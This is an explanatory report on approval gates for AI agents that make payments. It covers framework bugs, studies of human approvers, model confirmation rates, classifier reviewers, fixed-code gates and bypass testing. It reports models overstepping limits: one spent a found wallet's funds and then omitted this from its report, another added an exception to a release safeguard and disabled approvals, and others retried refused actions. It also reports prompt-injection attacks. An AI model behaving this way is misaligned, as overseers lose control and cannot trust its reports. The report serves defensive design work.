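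In August, Khan reported that LangGraph 1.2.9 had fixed two faults that made earlier releases repeat completed work, but that it could act on one approval several times. When two processes delivered an approval at the same moment, the approved action ran twice in all ten trials, and with 16 processes it ran 16 times. LangGraph's records showed only one result. A company might encounter this if two of its servers both handled the finance manager's click. A duplicate approval that arrived after the run had finished did no harm.

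Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before the step starts, so only one can succeed. The first version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, which was too late because the action had already run. The second version made it when LangGraph loaded the waiting request, and the action ran exactly once in every trial, including those with processes on two machines. Khan distributes the repair as an add-on called REMIT, in which this protection is off by default.

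Khan found another fault in all five LangGraph versions tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. If someone returned to a saved approval request and gave a different answer, LangGraph applied the first answer again. In all 80 runs with two Claude models, the tool ran a second time with the old value. A manager who went back to correct an approved amount could trigger a second payment of the wrong amount.

Two independent studies from November support parts of this account. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) examines systems based on LangGraph. Approving each call separately worked in all nine workflows that used it. Deep Agents, which collects several calls into one review, ran a call after a person had rejected it. The study also confirmed that completed work can be repeated. When its researchers put a completed file edit and a pending one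 in the same step, the completed edit ran again after approval, and the duplicate broke the program. LangGraph's documentation warns against that arrangement.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, examined whether software carries out a person's decision. They also checked that approved actions happened, since a gate that refuses everything would pass a test that only checked rejections. They did not repeat Khan's test of parallel work during the pause.

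CrewAI 1.15.37 respected all 672 rejections but left 336 of 672 approved actions undone, because it saved the approval and then failed to schedule the step again. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations in each of three tasks when both approvals arrived in a single reply. Failing to carry out an approved action does not bypass the approval gate, but it can lead to duplicate payments. A manager who sees that an approved payment hasn't gone out may approve it again or pay by hand, and the company could pay twice if somebody later restarts the original run.

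Agno, another framework, made the more dangerous error of acting on approvals that no longer held. Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer on the condition that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and Agno still made the transfer in all four trials. It also carried out an approved transfer after the user had withdrawn the approval in a later message, again in all four trials. EffectMatch's recheck is meant to catch this kind of problem, where an approval is genuine but out of date.

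Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting business software. In 4 of 59 workflows (7%), the protected action went ahead after somebody chose "Reject". Three did not check the response, so they sent a customer reply, queued a video and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. The researchers had selected workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so the 7% is not an estimate for n8n users in general. An inspection that only checked whether an approval step existed would have passed all four faulty workflows.

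## Studies of the people who approve

Even if the software works perfectly, the gate stops a fake 48,000-euro invoice only if the finance manager notices it is fake. Approving it would be a bad decision rather than a bypass, but the company would lose the same amount.

Most research on approval decisions involves software developers, whose coding agents may ask for approval dozens of times a day. A finance manager probably sees far fewer requests, so the results may apply less well to payments.

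### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

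Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The decline fits that description. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, since about 83% did so even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, or may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs. The decline is also less certain than the overall result, because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts before the swap, the testers who reached it late may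 have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to justify making auto mode the default for several plans a week later, and a poor human score makes auto mode look better. The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the score, since participants may take more care when they know someone is evaluating them and less when they have nothing of their own at stake. With 1,053 participants, chance would shift the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points. The study is good evidence that people can be very bad at this kind of checking, but its figure is not a usable estimate for a finance manager who is responsible for the company's money.

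It is also unclear how well the testers could read commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption. The programmer Simon Willison quoted that caption the next day in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

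Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% success rate unless people are much more attentive to rare, important requests. They may well be, but the experiment did not test this.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show whether they are careless, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests should have been refused. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a reviewer who catches every harmful one approves 98%, only two percentage points less than someone who approves everything without reading it.

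Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic's figures from June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

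Switching off approval prompts can be a considered choice. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This can work for code that a developer can restore, but a payment may go through before anyone interrupts.

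A developer who works alone and switches off the approval prompts has chosen to have no gate, so this is not a bypass. In a company that requires approval, an employee who could switch off the prompts could bypass the gate, so an administrator should control that setting.

### What approvers report about themselves

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. If that is accurate, many quick approvals concern harmless actions. People may overestimate their own care, though, and most of Anthropic's testers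 approved a command that should have stood out.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not necessarily review the agents' actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so.

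Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives companies little reason to rely on warning approvers about the dangers.

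Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of risky action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps because it gives the developer something concrete to check.

### Approvers without a technical background

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions.

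That is far better than 13.6%, but the tasks were very different. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third were for actions the user hadn't requested, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The actions also varied in seriousness. Of 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

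A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, including 24 of 56 that they had earlier said the agent should never take.

Yan could not determine why this group approved more. They felt no less in control than the others, so approvers' sense of control is not a reliable measure of how well a company's gate works. The experiment put no real money or data at risk, and people might be stricter when the money or data is their own.

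### When acceptable approvals add up

A finance manager can read every request carefully and still approve something the company has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. Only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the auditor was not supposed to receive.

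Approving the request would not be a bypass, and a gate with all six properties could still let it through.

The researchers built an interface that shows the user's original restriction at the top and the exact pending action below it. One sentence then states the combined effect, in this case that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records on which that sentence is based. The interface does not label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

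They compared it with three other interfaces. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface, each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
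| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's restriction and all earlier steps in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence view | The same facts as the log, arranged around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, reviewers with the consequence view approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps with each interface. The volunteers saw violations far more often than most approvers would, and rarer violations would probably be harder to catch.

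Even with the consequence view, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with a conventional prompt. Half a minute is reasonable for a 48,000-euro payment, but for a developer who gets hundreds of prompts a day, it would add hours of work and probably more fatigue.

The volunteers always saw a correct statement of the consequence. In a real system, a monitor has to work out the consequence from records of what the agent did. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and lacked the evidence to decide on six. When the researchers withheld some of the records, it detected 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A company that forgets to connect one of its tools to such a monitor could therefore show the finance manager an incomplete and falsely reassuring screen.

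### How often to ask and what to show

The developers who connect the gate to the agent usually decide how many requests approvers get and what those requests display. Asking for approval more often is not always safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more requests let more dangerous actions through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so a company cannot use the simulation to work out how many requests its finance manager can handle. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives the assumption some support.

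Poor prompts and too many prompts both appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. A payment gate would have the same weakness if it asked the manager to approve "July batch" without listing the payees and amounts.

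Better warnings may help users notice when an agent misleads them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that few of its 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent did this, and concluded that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to verify. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers leave almost all oversight to users, while long use of automation erodes the skills users need for it.

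Grouping requests reduces interruptions but creates other problems. If the manager approves a whole plan at the start, the account and amount may not be set yet, so each payment in the plan still needs its own approval. A list of payments with these details filled in is safer, provided the manager can refuse one and approve the rest. The software must then carry out each decision separately. Deep Agents failed to do this, which shows that grouping requests can introduce a bypass.

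Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests by having the gate learn from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a lasting preference. The automatic approvals suggested in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* could therefore turn decisions made while tired or rushed into company policy. Yan proposes a narrower version. After repeated approvals for one recipient, the system offers a rule for that recipient alone, which the user must confirm. For payments, such a rule should also limit the amount.

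Refusals need as much thought as approvals. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex during debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Users sometimes want the agent to find another route, but if the finance manager refuses to pay a supplier who looks fraudulent and the agent then pays through a tool without a gate, the agent has bypassed the gate. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out every route to the same result. For the invoice, the gate could record the broader refusal as a block on the supplier, and the executor could check for that block before every payment.

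## Protections inside the model compared with separate gates

A finance manager can refuse a payment only if a request for approval arrives. A company can use three kinds of software to determine that the 48,000-euro invoice needs approval. The acting model may have learned in training to request approval before a consequential action. A second model can review each action the acting model proposes. Or fixed code, without a language model, can hold every payment until it finds a valid approval record.

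| | Acting model that asks first | Second model that reviews | Fixed code that requires a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it can judge** | The meaning of a request, including unusual ones | Whether an action fits what the user asked for | Whether the record is valid and matches the payment, but not whether the invoice is genuine |
| **What makes it fail** | Misunderstanding, eagerness to finish, prompt injection | Vague permission, missing information | An uncovered path, a wrong rule, a programming error |
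| **Pattern of failures** | Partly random, but similar situations tend to cause similar mistakes | Partly random, and sometimes the same mistakes as the acting model | Systematic, because the same input gives the same result every time |

### How often models ask when they should

OpenAI tests whether its models ask for confirmation and publishes the results in its safety reports, called system cards. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an early agent that used a web browser through screenshots and clicks. Before OpenAI added protections, the model made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks. Five were hard to undo or possibly severe, such as emailing the wrong person. OpenAI then had the model ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

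This figure is recall, the share of necessary questions that the model asked. It doesn't count unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. For bank transactions and some other high-stakes tasks, it had Operator refuse rather than ask for confirmation, and Operator did so in 94% of synthetic test cases. On sensitive sites such as email, the product also paused whenever the user stopped watching.

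OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the flagship, Terra and Luna. Sol's confirmation score was 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmations in general. The card does not define the score, but it is presumably the share of cases in which the model asked for confirmation when its instructions required it. The older GPT-5.2 scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, so newer models did not become more reliable at asking. Luna, the cheapest of the three, scored 1.00 on financial transactions. OpenAI does not report the number of test cases, and a difference of 0.02 could be chance.

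OpenAI puts the confirmation policy, the written rules for when the model should ask the user for approval, in the system message, which holds the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. Developers who build on the model can supply their own version. If a developer leaves out payments or writes the policy badly, the agent may ask much less often than the published scores suggest.

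OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures how much this text matters. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, on tasks made deliberately difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The metric is the rate of bad outcomes, so lower is better.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy | All bad outcomes, no policy | All bad outcomes, with policy |
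|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The rate for transactions can exceed the overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated it over a smaller set of tasks, presumably those where a transaction was possible.

Sol made 81% fewer unauthorised transactions with the written policy, which users get by default, than without it. Astra made only 37% fewer, but it started from a much lower rate, which suggests that its training had already achieved much of what the policy did for Sol.

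Sol scored 0.98 for asking before financial transactions, but had a 7.4% rate of unauthorised ones in a separate test. The first test measures whether the model asks, while the second measures what has happened by the end of a task that OpenAI designed to provoke failures. A model could also ask about one purchase and then make a different one. A company that expected a 2% failure rate from the first score could therefore see several times as many failures in difficult work.

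Asking for permission is also not enough if the model accepts a reply that isn't from the user. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%). But it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), and in some of these cases it had identified them as automated in its written reasoning. An executor that requires a signature from the manager's phone would not accept such a message.

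In the same exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even the lower rate would be too high for unapproved payments.

The models that followed in November seem to behave much like Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports similar results on most alignment tests, according to its summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a gate refuses a payment, the company should therefore learn of it from the executor's records rather than rely on the agent to mention it.

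Test results may not carry over to real work, particularly when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored. Surprisingly, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore seem more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how many of a company's payments will go out without the model asking first.

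### When the model sees no need to ask

GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted users' files without treating the deletion as dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the model wiped whole home directories, the folders that hold a user's own files. OpenAI said this had happened in "a handful" of cases, all with Full Access Mode on and no sandbox. It said the model tried to change the setting for a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake that should not happen even in an unprotected mode. It promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission modes.

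Training a model to ask before destructive actions helps little when the model has misidentified what it is about to destroy. Such failures are systematic, since the same kind of error caused the same damage for several users. There was no gate to bypass in this mode, and an approval prompt that showed only the command might not have saved the files. A fixed rule that identified the folder a command would delete, and blocked the command if that folder was a home directory, would have been more reliable.

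OpenAI had reported some warning signs in its GPT-5.6 card. On a test of how well models avoid overwriting a user's changes and data, Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Earlier models had received extra cautionary instructions, which OpenAI dropped for GPT-5.6 in favour of training. OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user wanted, although this remained rare. According to The Decoder, system prompts that demand persistence make the problem worse, so a developer who writes "do not give up" into an agent's instructions may weaken its tendency to ask.

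In another case, a model considered whether it had permission and reached the wrong answer. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes an internal model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family that OpenAI had asked to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find, but it found one and spent the test currency in it. In its reasoning log, the model judged this acceptable because the wallet's recovery phrase was public and the currency had no real-world value. The model then reported success without mentioning the wallet, and OpenAI discovered the incident three months later.

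No money was lost, but the case matters for payments because the model acted on its own estimate of harm instead of the owner's permission. A model could reason the same way about an invoice that looks genuine. A gate on the company's own bank tool would not have helped, because the model used a credential it had found elsewhere.

Models can also weaken the gate itself. To estimate how Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI gave it 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, a safeguard allowed software releases only from the main version of the code. Astra added an exception to the release script and then tried to use it. In another, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission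 and turned off approval for individual actions.

Serious cases occurred in only about 0.06% of tasks, but they show that a gate has to be tamper-proof even when the model usually behaves well.

### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of a reviewing model. Reading files and searching text need no review, and neither do edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Everything else, including terminal commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. When a user switches to auto mode, the software suspends broad permission rules, such as one that allows every terminal command, because they would let dangerous actions skip the classifier.

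The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like a prompt injection.

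The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again with written reasoning and can reverse the filter's decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three datasets.

| Test data | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 actions from employees' real work | Harmless actions blocked (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
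| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous actions allowed (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed (misses) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions, or about nine of 52, a rate Anthropic calls "the honest number". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests, so later versions may do better or worse.

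In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but took something the user had written as permission for it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would accept this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good. These misses are therefore largely systematic, so running the same classifier again would probably not catch many of them.

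The design is weak at checking invoice payments. Suppose the user writes "pay this month's suppliers" and the agent proposes to pay 48,000 euros to some account. The classifier does not receive the invoice or the supplier's record, so it cannot determine whether the account number came from the company's files or from a forged email. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection. A fixed rule that compares the account number with the one stored for the supplier would provide the missing check.

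A blocked agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it sensibly fails closed by ending the session.

Whether agents respect such refusals depends on the model. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, for some commands that run outside its sandbox. OpenAI tested what its models did right after a refusal. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited a badly configured reviewer, while Astra never tried to get around it. When the obstacle was an access error or a policy warning in the workplace software, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but a reviewer should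 still be designed for agents that retry a refused action in a slightly different form.

### Fixed rules and silent mistakes

Fixed code can apply a precise rule every time, though it cannot interpret a vague request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such rules on simulated airline customer service. The agent's instructions contained the airline's policy, but the booking tools did not enforce it. If the agent tried to cancel a ticket against the policy, the tool cancelled it and reported no error. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

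They wrote four gates, each a small program that computes

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

just before a tool changes anything. One gate checks whether a ticket is eligible for cancellation. Another rejects any change to the number of passengers. A rejected call never reaches the tool, and the agent receives the reason so that it can try something else.

The gates raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost identical when Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 runs per condition. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change in the other 24 tasks could be due to chance. The more capable GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the true gain could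 be close to zero.

In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate read the booking from the database, so the customer's lie didn't affect the check. The finance manager's gate can have the same advantage if it takes the supplier's details from a source the agent cannot edit.

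The study also shows that a fixed rule can fail badly. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were. A person or a model might have noticed that the baggage rule was wrong, but code repeats an error until somebody corrects it. In one task, the agent repeatedly met the same rejection and never found an acceptable solution.

Unlike an approval gate, these gates involve no person. The experiment is good evidence that fixed checks can catch violations that a model commits despite its instructions, but it does not test whether an approval is genuine. The researchers also wrote the rules and tested them on the same set of tasks. If the gates' own code crashes, they let actions through, which avoids needless interruptions in a benchmark but would be wrong for payments.

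Fixed rules add little where a tool already enforces them. In a retail version of the test, the tools already rejected most forbidden requests, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when gates were added, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from an error in one gate that blocked valid corrections.

### A thousand payments

Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 payments a year that need the manager's approval. If the model asks for approval 98% of the time, it will make about 20 payments without asking. If those 20 are a random sample, most will be for genuine bills. If five of the 1,000 payments are for fraudulent invoices, the expected number of these paid without approval is 5 × 0.02, or 0.1 a year.

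That calculation stops working when somebody attacks the model, because an attacker can make it fail specifically on the fraudulent invoices and can try repeatedly. OpenAI reports a test with 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Repeating an attempt against fixed code produces the same result each time, provided the attacker cannot change what the code checks.

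A fixed gate that works correctly misses none of the payments on paths it covers and all of the payments on paths it does not. If the gate covers a share *c* of *N* payments, and the model fails to ask about a share *m* of the rest, then the number that goes out without any question is

*N* × (1 − *c*) × *m*

Suppose 950 payments go through the gated tool and 50 through a tool that someone forgot to gate. The table shows how much the outcome depends on whether the model's failures fall on those 50. The rows with a reviewing model use auto mode's 17% miss rate only as an illustration, because Anthropic measured it on coding.

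| Protection | Assumption | Payments with no question or block |
|---|---|---:|
| Model that asks in 98% of cases | No other check | 20 |
| The same model and a reviewing model | The reviewer misses 17% of the remaining cases | 3.4 |
| The same model and a reviewing model | The reviewer misses exactly the same cases | 20 |
| Fixed gate | Covers every path | 0 |
| Fixed gate | Covers 950 of 1,000 | 50 |
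| Fixed gate and the model | The model fails equally often on every path | 1 |
| Fixed gate and the model | All 20 of the model's failures are on the forgotten path | 20 |
| Fixed gate and the model | An attacker controls the model and uses the forgotten path | 50 |

The model is most useful as a backup when its failures have different causes from the gate's. If a developer forgets to connect a new payment tool to the gate, a careful model may still ask before using it. Asking is weaker than a real approval because the tool's executor does not check who answered, but it gives somebody a chance to notice the problem.

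The model's own protections and a separate gate fail together when one cause affects both. The developer who forgot the new tool may also have written the confirmation policy and left it out of that too. A forged supplier record can mislead the acting model, the reviewing model and the manager. In the AgentCore flaw, the acting model never ran, so its training could not have helped.

Some of OpenAI's results suggest that a separate reviewer helps less when the model itself makes fewer mistakes. The developer site Tenten gives rates of unintended behaviour from OpenAI's internal tests of agents that operate a computer. Auto-review reduced Sol's rate by about 80%, from 22.0% to 4.3%, but reduced Astra's by only 25%, from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra's remaining mistakes may be ones that a reviewing model also finds difficult, although at such low rates the difference could partly be chance. Multiplying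 the two miss rates is therefore not a reliable way for a company to estimate the combined rate.

### Whether a model can be the control

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, who argue that "the model is never the control". They want a policy engine outside the model to check every tool call and refuse whatever the rules don't permit. Their main reason is that this check keeps working when the model misbehaves or an attacker has manipulated its instructions. High-impact actions would go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions could run unattended if confidence is high.

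Anthropic has more confidence in a model's judgement. Vorwerck (*Running auto mode in production*, 2026) reports that the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers who clicked through prompts, and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command, which supports the first claim. The AWS and SANS approach sends high-impact actions to a person, so it works only if that person is paying attention.

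OpenAI's position lies somewhere between these. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) put more weight on combining safeguards, so that protection does not depend on any one of them. For models still in development, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

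The AWS and SANS arguments seem right for payments. A company can specify exactly what a valid payment approval looks like, so there is little reason to let a model decide whether one exists. Anthropic's argument is stronger for coding, where an agent may run hundreds of different commands a day and nobody can write a precise rule for each. Even in coding, fixed code sends the actions to the classifier, so the acting model cannot decide whether they are reviewed.

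The two sides also differ less in practice than in their slogans. Anthropic, too, wants people to review high-stakes changes, and the customers in Vorwerck's promotional article have added their own limits. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns auto mode off for work on live systems and checks each tool call by hand.

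A reviewing model could check the 48,000-euro invoice before the request reaches the finance manager. If it has access to the supplier's records, it could flag that the supplier's account number changed last week. The executor should still require the manager's approval when the reviewing model finds nothing wrong.

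## How to test that a gate cannot be skipped

A company can test whether its executor refuses an unapproved payment by attempting one where no real money can move. This takes an isolated copy of the gate, with the same software versions, settings and approval policy as the original. The copy has invented suppliers, test accounts for the approvers, and a dummy bank, a small program that accepts payment instructions and records each one. No credential in the copy should work outside it. Before the first test, somebody should confirm that the copy can't reach the real bank.

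### Listing every path and every credential

The first step is to list every way to make a payment, preferably by working backwards from the bank. The bank can tell the company which credentials can start a payment, and the company then looks for every program and person able to read each one. Starting from the agent's tools would miss routes that nobody thinks of as part of the agent, such as a folder of payment files that the bank collects every night.

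| Path to a payment | What might use it | What the check should find |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool behind the gate | The agent | It pays only with a valid approval. |
| Direct connection to the bank | Any program that can read the bank credential | Only the executor can read it. |
| Nightly payment file | Any program that can write to the folder | Only the executor can write there. |
| The bank's website | An agent with a browser in which an employee is signed in | The agent's browser has no such session. |
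| Old keys and second accounts | Any program that can read old configuration files | The bank rejects the old keys, and only the executor can use the second account. |
| Creating a new key or user at the bank | An administrator's account | The agent cannot use that account. |
| Emergency override | An administrator | The agent cannot trigger it. |

The approval software belongs on the list too. AWS documents a pattern for its workflow service, Step Functions, in which reviewers use an approval app that holds the credentials needed to continue the workflow. Anyone who can change that app's code could therefore release a payment without the manager's approval. AWS's service for building agents, Bedrock Agents, can hand a proposed call back to the company's own application, which may change the parameters before going further. The company then has to check what reaches the bank after the application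 has handled the call.

Models also request tools that don't exist. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, excluded 117 of 1,000 runs with Llama 3.3 because the model had invented tool names. The part of the harness that handles unknown names is another path that could bypass the gate, so it should refuse these requests.

Once the list is complete, a script running with the agent's permissions tries to read each credential and to contact the dummy bank directly. Every attempt should fail. It helps to give each credential holder in the copy a different dummy credential, so that the dummy bank's record shows which path let a payment through.

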